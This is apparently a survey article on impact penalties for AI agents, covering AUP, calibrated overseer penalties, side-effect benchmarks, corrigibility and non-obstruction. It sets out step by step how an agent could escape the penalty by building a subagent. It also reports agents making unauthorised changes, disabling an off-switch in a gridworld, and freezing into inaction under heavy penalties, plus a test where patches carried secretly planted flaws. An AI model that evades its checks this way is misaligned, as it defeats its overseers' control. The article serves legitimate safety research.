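AUP reduced side effects in every task, but the simple penalty prevented more in two of the three tasks where little changed unless the agent acted. AUP had the clearest advantage where new cells kept appearing, because the simple penalty also counts changes the agent didn't make. AUP also penalised agents only slightly for moving crates and putting them back.

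The size of the benefit is uncertain. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and results depended on which levels were randomly generated. In a second experiment on the first task, with the same settings but different levels, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, up from 28% in the first experiment, and earned 98% as much reward. Results tended to worsen as the number of training levels grew, although AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO in every configuration they tried.

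Two findings remain unexplained. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one, whereas more goals had helped in the gridworlds. AUP also raised the reward on two tasks, although a penalty should hinder the task if it has any effect. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning. If so, some of AUP's success may have little to do with preserving abilities.

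### Why random goals protect things nobody named

If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects". Five random goals were enough in the gridworlds, which suggests that many goals depend on the same things, like the clean floor in the earlier example of spilt paint.

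A simple calculation shows how far this protection extends. Suppose that only the final state matters and that each random goal has one best state, equally likely to be any state the agent can reach. An action that makes half of these states unreachable, such as jamming the crate in a corner, then has a 97% chance ($1 - 0.5^5$) of lowering the attainable utility of at least one of five random goals.

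If an action removes only 1% of the states, the probability falls to about 5%, and a designer would need about 300 random goals to raise it to 95%. Random goals are therefore unlikely to protect anything that few other goals depend on. A family photograph may be irreplaceable to its owner, but deleting it would hardly affect whether random goals can be achieved.

The method should also fail when the damage is far from anything the auxiliary goals depend on, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Some damage doesn't affect the agent's abilities at all. For example, an assistant that sends a confidential message to the wrong person can still do everything it could before. Even when damage does affect the agent's abilities, the agent has to estimate them well enough to notice the change. In SafeLife, auxiliary goals based on more detailed encodings were harder for agents to learn and usually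 led to more side effects.

### Replacing abilities with overseers' scores

Some later methods keep AUP's comparison with inaction but change what they compare. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for instance, describes agents that estimate the value of states in imagined situations and are penalised only for actions with negative effects.

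William Overman and Mohsen Bayati made a larger change in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026. They identify three limits of AUP: the agent must compute the best achievable value of every auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and AUP gives no guarantee about how often violations will occur.

Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or anything else that gives each proposed action a number. If $q_i(s,a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for action $a$, and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

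$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the main agent's own score. In a tie, it chooses the default.

This makes the method practical for language models, but the penalty now measures how much the overseers' ratings of an action differ from their ratings of the default, which need not reflect anyone's ability to achieve anything. As in AUP, improvements count too, so an action is penalised even if every overseer rates it better than the default.

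The second change is that λ adjusts itself during use. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong, and updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of violations that the user will accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a violation raises λ by 0.27 and a safe action lowers it by 0.03. Nine safe actions cancel one violation, so λ stays level if one action in ten is a violation. More frequent violations raise λ, so the system chooses the default more often, while rarer ones lower it and give the agent more freedom.

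Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. Suppose $\bar\lambda$ is 3, $\lambda_0$ is 0, $\eta$ is 0.3 and the target is 5%. The limit is then about 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

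The proof depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The default action never causes a loss.
- At least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default.
- The system observes each loss exactly and immediately.

The last assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. The effect of a limited delay, or of random errors that average out to zero, shrinks over time. But if the errors are consistently in one direction, the long-run violation rate can exceed the target by as much as the size of the error.

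The overseers don't have to be good to block harmful actions. If they barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, λ keeps rising until the system chooses the default. But better overseers let the agent do more useful work, because λ can stay smaller. If the main agent's score for an action is never more than 1 above its score for the default, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, a λ of 2 is enough to block them all. If some harmful actions have a penalty of only 0.05, blocking them all may take a λ of 20, which could also block many harmless ones.

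### Did the calibrated version work?

Overman and Bayati's main test used 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a moderate one and a minimal one, which served as the default. On average, half of the thorough patches were written under secret instructions to insert a security flaw. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, then reviewed the patches, each with only four randomly chosen files from the project for context.

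The first three columns of the table give their results. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the expected result of choosing at random between the thorough and minimal patches, in the proportion that gives the same rate of flaws.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by random choice at the same flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
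| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target, as the theory predicts, but the benefit to performance was much less impressive. At a target of 5%, the system solved 14.3% of the problems, less than half as many as the unrestricted agent. Random choice would have done almost as well, since the largest gap in the table is 1.2 percentage points, or about four problems out of 300. The overseers seem to have done little to help distinguish sound patches from flawed ones.

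Random choice, however, works only if the designer knows in advance how often the thorough patch contains a flaw. The calibrated system doesn't need to know this, and it can adjust if the rate changes. In another test, the chance of a secret instruction jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The target rate of flaws was 5%. After the jump, the calibrated system's rate was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote whose threshold also adjusted automatically.

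The agent lost less reward in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced them from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward. A language model classified the violations, and an outside judge might have classified them differently. The model's classifications also determined the default action and the loss that the system observed.

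Overman and Bayati compared their method with AUP in a gridworld where an agent had to avoid trampling wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods used ordinary Q-values, so the only difference was whether λ could change. At almost the same violation rate, about 22.5%, the agent earned a reward of 70 with an adjustable λ and 62 with a fixed one.

On one sample route in each season, the adjustable version did less harm in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider this the right tradeoff because the agent explored much more in winter. But total harm on the two routes was slightly higher with the adjustable version (116 against 107). The loss recorded only whether the agent had harmed any wildlife at each step, not how much.

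The method is least suitable for preventing the kind of loss AUP was originally meant to avoid. It learns from violations only after they happen, so it can't prevent the first one, even if that one is irreversible. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring for those separately.

### Side effects in language-model agents

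Two recent benchmarks measure the side effects of language-model agents doing everyday tasks with email, files and other software. Neither uses AUP or any similar penalty, so they show how large the problem is but not whether AUP would solve it.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested each of 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed which changes each request authorised and counted any others as collateral damage. For example, a request to reply to a customer's email doesn't authorise commenting on a linked internal ticket.

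The models met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% includes runs on ambiguous requests, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. These requests had no goal to meet, so every run on them counted as a success. Without them, the figure was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completed a clear task but also made an unauthorised change.

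When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking for clarification 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. Training may not easily fix this. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), no trained version of a small agent learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

Side effects did not depend only on how much a model got done. DeepSeek V3.2 met 87.6% of goals and made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, while GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of goals and made such changes in 7.5% of runs. The benchmark doesn't measure how serious the changes were. Some could have been trivial, although half of the affected runs included one visible to outsiders.

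Newer models still cause side effects when a task encourages them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes coding tasks slightly in ways that might lead an agent to do damage. In one task, the agent has to append one file to another with a script that won't add the same content again on a second run. One agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change.

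Leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks correctly but only 37% without causing the harm in question. We can't infer much about ordinary use from these numbers, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which weaker models had already caused harm, and then chose the best 150 of 1,046. But the results show that stronger models often make the same mistakes, and that an ordinary test of task success can miss those mistakes completely.

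AUP might penalise emptying the file if one of the auxiliary goals required its contents. It would be much less likely to penalise forwarding an email to the wrong person, since the agent's abilities would stay the same.

### When a penalty stops the agent from working

Any penalty on actions gives an agent a reason to do nothing. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that agents became more cautious when the penalty's weight, λ, reached a final value of 0.5, and at higher values they eventually stopped moving. Raising λ gradually helped because the agent learned the task before the penalty became severe. Caution can also make episodes longer. On the task with extra green cells, they lasted about 780 steps with AUP and 472 without it.

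Another approach is to limit how much performance the agent may give up. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent puts its assigned task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of performance, called the *slack*. In the earlier crate example, pushing the crate into the corner was worth 1, the detour 0.9 and doing nothing 0. With a slack of 0.1, the robot can take the detour but can't do nothing. With a slack of 0.05, it has to push the crate into the corner, however much damage that does.

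In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested penalties when training language-model agents. When they trained agents with a penalty but no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. They then penalised specific forbidden actions and also rewarded the final result. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, this reduced a small model's destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive.

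Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. But the model failed about nine tasks in ten either way, so the test can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. On simpler tasks that the agents could usually solve, Li and Shi reduced violations to nearly zero and kept success high. This also required rewards for the permitted alternative and a few demonstrations of it.

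Li and Shi avoided inaction partly by penalising only actions that a program could recognise as bad, such as deleting a database. They had to write the program's rules by hand, so their method relies on a list of forbidden actions, which Turner and colleagues had designed AUP to avoid.

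## Does preserving the AI's abilities protect people's?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures only what the AI itself could achieve, so it protects what people can achieve only to the extent that the two are correlated.

### Why one might stand in for the other

Turner's case for the substitution rests on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that unaligned AI systems cause catastrophes because they seek power for their own goals. If so, an AI with no reason to gain power has no reason to take it from people. Turner sums up the instruction as "make paperclips" or "paint the car pink", followed by "but don't gain power". The instruction doesn't mention people or their values, but if the conjecture is right, an AI that follows it still leaves people about as able to get what they want as before.

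The table shows where the substitution works and where it doesn't. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that each unit of a resource can produce one unit of value for any goal.

| What the AI does | Change in the AI's ability | Change in people's ability | Does AUP penalise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 units from people | +6 | −6 | Yes |
| Burns 6 units that both could have used | −6 | −6 | Yes |
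| Locks a shared store of 6 units and keeps the only key | 0 | −6 | No |
| Clears a blocked road to 6 units that both can then use | +6 | +6 | Yes |

The conjecture is about the first row. In the third row, as with the budget that an AI would not release, people lose out while the AI's own abilities stay the same. An AI can cause this kind of loss without seeking power. For example, a household robot that can climb over boxes might stack them in a doorway and shut in someone who uses a wheelchair. The conjecture does not cover this case because it is about catastrophes, not ordinary harm.

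The case in the first row is the most important one for AUP to handle correctly, but a capable agent may be able to make it look like the case in the third row.

### The subagent problem

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes how an agent can build a second agent, called a *subagent*, and arrange matters so that the first agent's measured abilities never change.

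His example is a gridworld with two buttons. The agent's task is to have any robot press the blue button, for a reward of 1. The only auxiliary goal is to have any robot press the red button, which is eight steps from the agent. At a discount rate of 0.9, the agent's attainable utility for the red button is therefore $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. Parts for a second robot lie next to the agent.

Suppose first that the penalty uses the inaction baseline and counts only gains. If the agent had never moved, it would still be eight steps from the red button, so it incurs a penalty whenever it comes closer than that. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 steps but passes near the red one. A winding corridor avoids the penalty but takes 28 steps, which reduces the discounted reward from 0.39 to 0.05.

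The agent's third choice is to build a helper that walks the direct route while the agent stays where it started. When the helper is one step from the red button, the helper's attainable utility for pressing it is 0.9. But the penalty depends on the agent's attainable utility, which is still 0.43 because the agent is still eight steps away. If building the helper takes 10 steps, the blue button is pressed after 19 steps and the discounted reward is 0.14, almost three times the reward for taking the corridor. Building is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer than 19 steps.

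This works only if the agent gives up control. If the agent could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, shouting would be the agent's best way to get the red button pressed, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. The agent therefore has to set the helper's program early and make it hard to change.

The agent also has to keep the helper off the red button. If the helper's direct route crossed that button, the agent could get it pressed just by waiting, so its measured ability to do so would climb towards 1 as the helper approached. Armstrong concludes that the penalty is weaker but hasn't disappeared. It now works as a rule against doing something rather than against being *able* to do it. If the auxiliary goal were "control the world's computers", the helper could still gain that ability and hold it in reserve.

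The stepwise baseline, which AUP normally uses, fails more completely if the agent looks only one step ahead:

1. The agent assembles the helper without legs. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable utility is the same as if it had done nothing.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and whatever the agent likes after that. The quickest way to the red button hasn't changed.
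3. It attaches the legs. The helper will stand still for two turns, so it can't get in the way of an agent that sets off for the red button now.
4. The agent does nothing from then on. Its action is now identical to the baseline, so the penalty is zero at every step, whatever the helper does.

Inaction rollouts, which compare predictions several steps ahead, prevent this complete escape. They predict what happens while the agent does nothing, and since the agent does plan to do nothing, the prediction includes the helper's behaviour. The result is much the same as with the inaction baseline, and the helper has some restrictions, but fewer than the agent that made it.

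Penalties for lost ability are harder to evade. In another version of the example, the agent has only one set of legs and must give them to the helper. The red button is 15 steps away, so if the helper doesn't take orders, the agent's attainable utility falls from 0.21 to zero and it incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys, but then it hasn't lost any ability. Armstrong therefore thinks that subagents undermine AUP more than they undermine relative reachability. AUP was supposed to stop agents from becoming too powerful, but an agent can get around this by giving the extra power to a subagent. Subagents don't help an agent to evade the purpose of relative reachability, which was to keep enough options open.

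### Can a better penalty count the helper?

One obvious fix is to add the helper's abilities to the agent's. The designer would then have to define "helper", and Armstrong doubts that a good definition exists. A boulder rolling past the red button could do the same job as a robot programmed to walk straight ahead. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to turn south, and the robot's program prevents a turn just as firmly as the boulder's momentum does.

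A reader suggested that the problem lies in comparing the agent's ability with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. But if the penalty covered anyone's success at the auxiliary goal, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming good at it. The reader concluded that robust measures would have to be more complicated and depend on facts about the world, much as societies use many rules to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase their child breaks. Turner disagreed, saying that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. SafeLife is some evidence that simple measures scale, but nothing in it can build a subagent.

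Armstrong's example has one auxiliary goal, but a real penalty might have thousands, each constraining what the helper may do. He answers that an agent with more goals to satisfy in the real world also has far more actions to choose from, and that a clever agent can meet many constraints at once. The agent also doesn't have to reduce the penalty to zero, only below what it would have incurred by doing the job itself. This is plausible, but he hasn't demonstrated it outside small examples.

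The agent can also lower the penalty without a subagent. In the gridworld, if the agent could stop itself from turning while it walked, it could go straight past the red button, because it would be unable to turn aside and press it. Armstrong thinks the general fault is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. A companion post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces a related problem to the same source. An agent with such a penalty may later want to depart from the plan it now prefers, and the post attributes this to the step in which the penalty searches over the agent's own policies, not to the baseline resetting every turn.

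In 2020 Turner proposed a redesign intended to rule out such tricks. He had noticed another loophole. If the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, an agent could build a machine that monitors the agent and restrains it whenever it pursues that goal. The agent's measured ability to stay switched on would then remain the same, however much power it gained for its real goal.

So he replaced the auxiliary goals with the main goal $R$. An agent wants power in order to achieve $R$, and it can't become better at achieving $R$ without becoming better at achieving $R$. After some further changes, the penalty is

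$$\lambda \, \frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s_\varnothing)],\ 0\big)}{V_R^*(s) - Q_R^*(s, \varnothing)}$$

where $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ is the state after doing nothing. The top line is the gain in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, and losses no longer count. The bottom line is what the agent gives up by waiting for one step.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9, the agent's attainable utility is 10, and it would still be 10 after a step of waiting. Waiting then loses 1, because 10 a step later is worth only 9 now. If the best plan starts with a step that earns no reward, that step must raise attainable utility to about 11.1, so its penalty is about 1.1λ. A milder action that raises it only to 10.2 has a penalty of 0.2λ. In the off-switch gridworld, the new agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the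 earlier version without a model did so at any λ up to 1.

Armstrong found a way round this too, using a problem that another forum user had first pointed out. Suppose that building a helper is close to the best plan for $R$. The agent programs the helper with two rules. If the helper is finished on time, it restrains the agent for one turn and then maximises $R$. If it is finished a turn late, it maximises $R$ at once. Either way, it starts maximising $R$ on the same turn, so continuing to build is worth no more to the agent than pausing. The penalty is therefore about zero at every step, and once the helper exists, the agent does nothing for ever.

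Turner basically agreed and listed this among the remaining problems. He also pointed out that people had declared AUP doomed several times before, and the fault had usually been a fixable design choice. That record gives some grounds for hope, although none of his improvements solved this problem.

The redesigned penalty also no longer covers ordinary side effects. If the main goal doesn't involve vases, breaking one doesn't change the agent's ability to achieve it. One critic thought the redesign couldn't avoid such side effects even in principle. The critic also asked for a demonstration with an agent that could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. Lowering λ might move the agent straight from doing nothing to taking over the world, and a test in one off-switch world can't rule that out.

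### Useless or unsafe?

The strawberry example points to a broader doubt that doesn't depend on subagents. When Oliver Habryka explained a grant to Turner, he wrote that he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. In response, Turner asked other researchers for the best reasons for pessimism about impact measures.

Several of the replies concerned neutrality between values. Rohin Shah, who wrote much of the Alignment Newsletter, had already argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful all at once. He thought researchers had aimed for the first two and said little about whether the AI could still do anything worthwhile. He expected that a version of AUP strict enough to block catastrophic plans would also block most interesting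 ones, and that relaxing it would let both through.

Krakovna gave reasons to expect this. A goal that assigns random scores to states of the real world will mostly be about details such as the positions of air molecules, since these make up most of the differences between states. Every action also has large effects that nobody can predict. Taking a different route to work may change which people meet and which children are born, so no action has a low impact if the measure counts every effect. But if it leaves out unpredictable effects, an agent may have a reason to cause harm through them deliberately. Another respondent noted that the heat from a computer alters the weather and then everything else. The respondent suspected that, to tell important changes from trivial ones, an impact measure would need about as much information about human values as a system that learned those values directly,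 which would make the measure superfluous.

Turner thought these objections treated AUP as a measure of changes to the world. A measure based on reachable states would count rotating a distant part of the universe, or rearranging stars that nobody will ever reach, as an enormous change, but AUP would ignore both. The auxiliary goals can score what the agent observes instead of the positions of molecules, for example by rewarding blue pixels in its camera image. The agent can still do well at that goal if someone paints one wall yellow, because it can look elsewhere, but not if someone switches it off.

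The reply answers the point about air molecules better than it answers Shah. Even if AUP ranks plans by how much power they bring, λ has a useful range only if the gap between the penalties for good plans and catastrophic ones is wide enough. Turner's own condition for safely lowering λ from a high value is that any catastrophic plan should incur, say, ten times the penalty of the most disruptive plan that people would want.

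Suppose a good plan scores 1 on the main goal and has a scaled penalty of 0.1, while a catastrophic plan has a penalty of 1. As the designer lowers λ, the good plan becomes worthwhile once λ falls below 10. If the catastrophic plan scores 5 on the main goal, it becomes worthwhile only below 5, so the designer can stop in time. If it scores 20, it becomes worthwhile below 20, before the good plan does. A tenfold gap in penalties is therefore enough only when the catastrophic plan scores less than ten times as much as the good one, which depends on the task.

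Krakovna herself doubted that neutrality was worth insisting on, because an impact measure only has to be easier to build than a full account of human values. She suggested choosing auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of things people care about and relying on the overlap between abilities to cover the rest. This gives up some of AUP's appeal, but it would help with losses like the locked store if the goals were about what people can do.

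One respondent added that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes. An AI that was safe only in that sense might still do a lot of damage while inventing a better widget. People could justify using it to reduce larger risks, but not for everyday tasks.

### What if competitors leave the penalty out?

A working penalty protects people only from the systems that have it. One of the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* that Turner himself listed is that safety measures take computing power, development time and training time, so competition encourages people to cut corners. He wrote that if developers can build powerful AI but can't align it, the first to set the limit too loosely or drop the measure "ends the game".

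Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in the same post, thinks things are more likely to go wrong gradually. AI would make the world change faster and become more complicated, and people would rely on AI to cope until they had little say over their future. He asks what "low impact" would mean for an AI whose job is to help people through such a period. The harmful course needn't involve more impact than the intended one. He thinks an impact penalty makes sense mainly where people have agreed not to transform the world and are worried about doing so by accident, and he doesn't expect that situation.

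*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies that nobody meant impact penalties to be a complete solution. They might, for instance, provide a margin for error when an objective is already roughly right. This fairly answers anyone who dismisses AUP for failing to solve competition between developers, which no objective for a single AI could do. But it doesn't answer Christiano, who questions whether such a penalty targets the likely danger.

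### Non-obstruction

If the AI's abilities are an unreliable guide to people's, a designer could try to define safety in terms of people's abilities directly. Turner did this in 2020 with *non-obstruction*. He imagines a game in which people first decide whether to switch an AI on. Let $S$ be a set of goals that people might have. For each goal $P$ in it, $\text{pol}(P)$ is the policy people would follow if they were trying to achieve $P$. An AI with policy $\pi_{AI}$ is non-obstructive with respect to $S$ if, for every $P$ in $S$,

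$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi_{AI}) \ \geq\ V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi_{AI})$$

The left side is how well people would do at $P$ with the AI on, and the right side is how well they would do with it off. Turner allows a small shortfall, so that trivial losses don't count.

His example has three possible outcomes: dogs, donuts and pancakes. Without the AI, people can choose dogs or donuts, but not pancakes. When the AI is on, it makes the choice, and this AI always chooses pancakes. The scores in the table are invented.

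| Scores for dogs, donuts, pancakes | Best result with the AI off | Result with the AI on | Obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 6 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 4, 10, 6 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| 4, 6, 10 | 6 | 10 | No |

An AI that always chose dogs or always chose donuts would also obstruct at least one of these goals, because any fixed outcome suits some people's goals and not others. To pass in all three rows, the AI has to let the result depend on what people want, for instance by adding pancakes to the menu and letting them choose.

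The policy function makes the test depend on people's actual competence. A paperclip maximiser obstructs almost every goal of ordinary people, but it might obstruct none if people were far more intelligent than it. The test also covers manipulation without defining it. If someone asks an AI which shoes to buy and ends up with blue ones whatever they originally wanted, switching the AI on has made them worse off for most goals they could have had.

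Turner uses non-obstruction to explain why people want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people change its policy and doesn't manipulate them. Nobody can write down exactly what they want, so it is risky to build an AI for one precise goal. An AI that people can correct is useful for many goals, because they can steer it towards whichever one they turn out to have. On this account, corrigibility is valuable because it usually leads to non-obstruction.

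Corrigibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to avoid obstructing people. Turner imagines an AI that hurts one random person each day and never resists being switched off, which is corrigible but plainly harmful. A corrigible AI might also act so fast that people can't correct it in time. By contrast, an AI that hid, replaced the little energy it used and destroyed itself once people had built something better wouldn't obstruct anyone, even though nobody could correct it.

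Shah thought corrigibility offers more than non-obstruction, which guarantees only that things don't get worse. In his view, people who can keep correcting a slow enough AI can make it steadily more helpful. He cited Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on updating the proxy, which guarantee an improvement under those conditions. Turner agreed that the results were suggestive but thought the conclusion would also depend on how capable the people were and which goals they might have.

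Under the comparison with "off", an AI that kills everyone counts as non-obstructive if another AI was about to destroy the world anyway. Turner answers that "off" should mean what people could do by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month or a year. He also accepts that several AIs could each pass the test but together push the world in a bad direction.

### What if people's own abilities are lopsided?

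Joe Collman, who had commented on a draft of Turner's post, objected that non-obstruction protects whatever people could achieve without the AI, including the results of their mistakes. Turner's graphs show people doing about equally well at most goals while the AI is off. Collman expects the line to have spikes, because people may become very good at optimising and then aim at slightly the wrong target. For example, they might irreversibly build a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles, in which those enthusiasts would do superbly and everyone else would do badly.

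An AI that must not lower people's prospects for *any* goal in $S$ then has to preserve the spike. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan scores 100 for Q and 40 for P. The AI knows of another plan that scores 99 for Q and 95 for P. People in doubt would want to hear about it, but hearing about it would lower the best they could do for Q from 100 to 99. Strict non-obstruction therefore requires the AI to say nothing. Collman adds that the AI might have to take irreversible steps to stop people from ever reaching the better plan.

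Turner replied that each point on the line assumes people are trying to achieve that goal, so one mistaken utopia wouldn't shape the whole line. An AI that gave people a large sum of money and switched itself off could help them with a goal and with its opposite. Collman answered that people can try hard to achieve a goal and still fail badly. For example, a hidden software error might turn every attempt to minimise something into an attempt to maximise it, so the money would make things worse.

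Another reader suggested that people could tell the AI that their goals weren't on a spike. Collman thought this would help only if it were true. He had considered having the AI compare its results with those of people who knew everything it knew. But an AI that overestimates people's competence can leave them needing a flawless plan to succeed, and it will still count as non-obstructive when they fail.

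Turner mainly replied that non-obstruction is a way of thinking about why corrigibility is good, and that he had never proposed it as a rule for an AI to follow. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe orbits but are not a method for reaching the moon. Nobody could compute people's best policy for every goal anyway. The two later agreed that the case was a real problem for the strict inequality and that a small margin would deal with its likely forms. If people need only keep 98% of what they could have achieved, the AI in the example is allowed to tell them about the better plan. Collman still wanted to know how large the margin would have to be in general.

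Non-obstruction remains a reasonable explanation after this exchange, which also shows why it would make a poor constraint. A rule that forbids any loss to any goal would allow an action that benefits a single goal by 1, but forbid an action that benefits every goal but one by 10 and sets that one back by 1.

### Formal guarantees for human control

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt analysed non-obstruction alongside related ideas in *Human Control*, a 2023 paper. Their central concept is *shutdown instructability*, a variant of corrigibility in which the AI follows its overseer's instructions to shut down and doesn't influence those instructions inappropriately. They prove that if an AI has this property, it shuts down when it should, people keep their autonomy, and the user doesn't come to harm.

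The guarantee depends on the overseer as well as the AI. An overseer who doesn't notice the damage will never give the instruction, so the AI's obedience won't protect them. Collman found the same weakness in $\text{pol}(P)$. Because of this weakness, the definition has to include a ban on misleading the overseer.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) keeps AUP, but as one of five separate objectives. In order of priority, the AI's objectives are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and performing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for an agent that can't observe the whole situation and has to work from its beliefs about it.

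Nayebi combines the objectives with weights so far apart that a lower one can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose each objective scores between 0 and 1 and the smallest difference that matters is 0.1. Weights of 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 are then enough. A loss of 0.1 on low impact lowers the total by 1.1, but the task can add at most 1. A loss of 0.1 on deference lowers the total by 1,464.1, but the other four objectives together can add at most 1,464.

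Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a one-round off-switch game, even though neither side has all the information. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents. If the agent has learned each objective with only a small error and its planning is close to optimal, the theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that it violates any of the safety properties. Nayebi also proves that if an adversary can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever stop being corrigible, although checks over a limited period are possible.

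This arrangement partly closes the gap between the AI's abilities and people's. The low-impact objective still measures only the AI's abilities, but the two highest-priority objectives concern people's ability to direct the AI and stop it. They wouldn't prevent the AI from locking the shared store, but people who noticed could tell it to hand over the key. The arrangement also raises Shah's question about usefulness in a new form, since in the example above no task is worth a noticeable impact. Developers would still have to train a system whose learned objectives are as accurate as the proofs require.

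### Making people more powerful

An AI could try to increase what people can do, instead of only avoiding losses. Turner mentioned *Assistance via Empowerment*, a 2020 paper by Yuqing Du and colleagues, as the only work he knew of that attempted this directly. *Empowerment* is a measure from information theory of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. In a world without chance events, it is the logarithm of the number of states the person can bring about within a fixed number of steps. Someone who can reach 8 states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and someone who can reach 16 has 4.

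Du and colleagues built an assistant that increases its user's empowerment instead of guessing the user's goal, since a wrong guess can make an assistant worse than none. It did well when the goal was ambiguous. However, empowerment counts the states a user can reach whether or not anyone would want them, so four new ways to arrange rubbish add as much as four new careers. The measure therefore shares part of the problem with random auxiliary goals.

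In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to define a more careful objective. Their measure covers a wide range of goals that people might have and allows for people's limited rationality and for social norms. Power counts for less if it is unequally distributed or at risk. As a simple illustration, suppose an AI can leave two people with power of 9 and 1, or with 4.5 each. The first option has the larger total, but if the AI adds the square roots instead, it gets 4 for the first and 4.24 for the second, so it prefers the equal split.

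The AI maximises this measure only "softly", meaning it favours actions with high scores but doesn't always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham work through several model situations and suggest that such an objective might be safer than giving an AI a utility function to maximise. Their method needs a model of the world that includes how people behave, which AUP's designers had hoped to do without.

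The distribution of empowerment among people matters even in very small worlds. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested assistants in gridworlds that contained more than one person. Assistants that learned to increase one person's empowerment sometimes greatly reduced a bystander's rewards and influence over the environment. The assistants were not told to harm the bystander, but their objective took only the user into account.

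Yang and colleagues found that an assistant that increased both people's empowerment together caused less of this damage, but its user earned less. So a designer who uses a measure of human ability must still decide whose ability counts and how much one person may lose for another's benefit.

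## Under what conditions would errors about different goals cancel?

An AI's objective will probably be wrong about many goals at once. It may value health slightly too much and privacy slightly too little. *Error offsetting* is the hope that mistakes about different goals cancel, so that the overall result is close to what people want.

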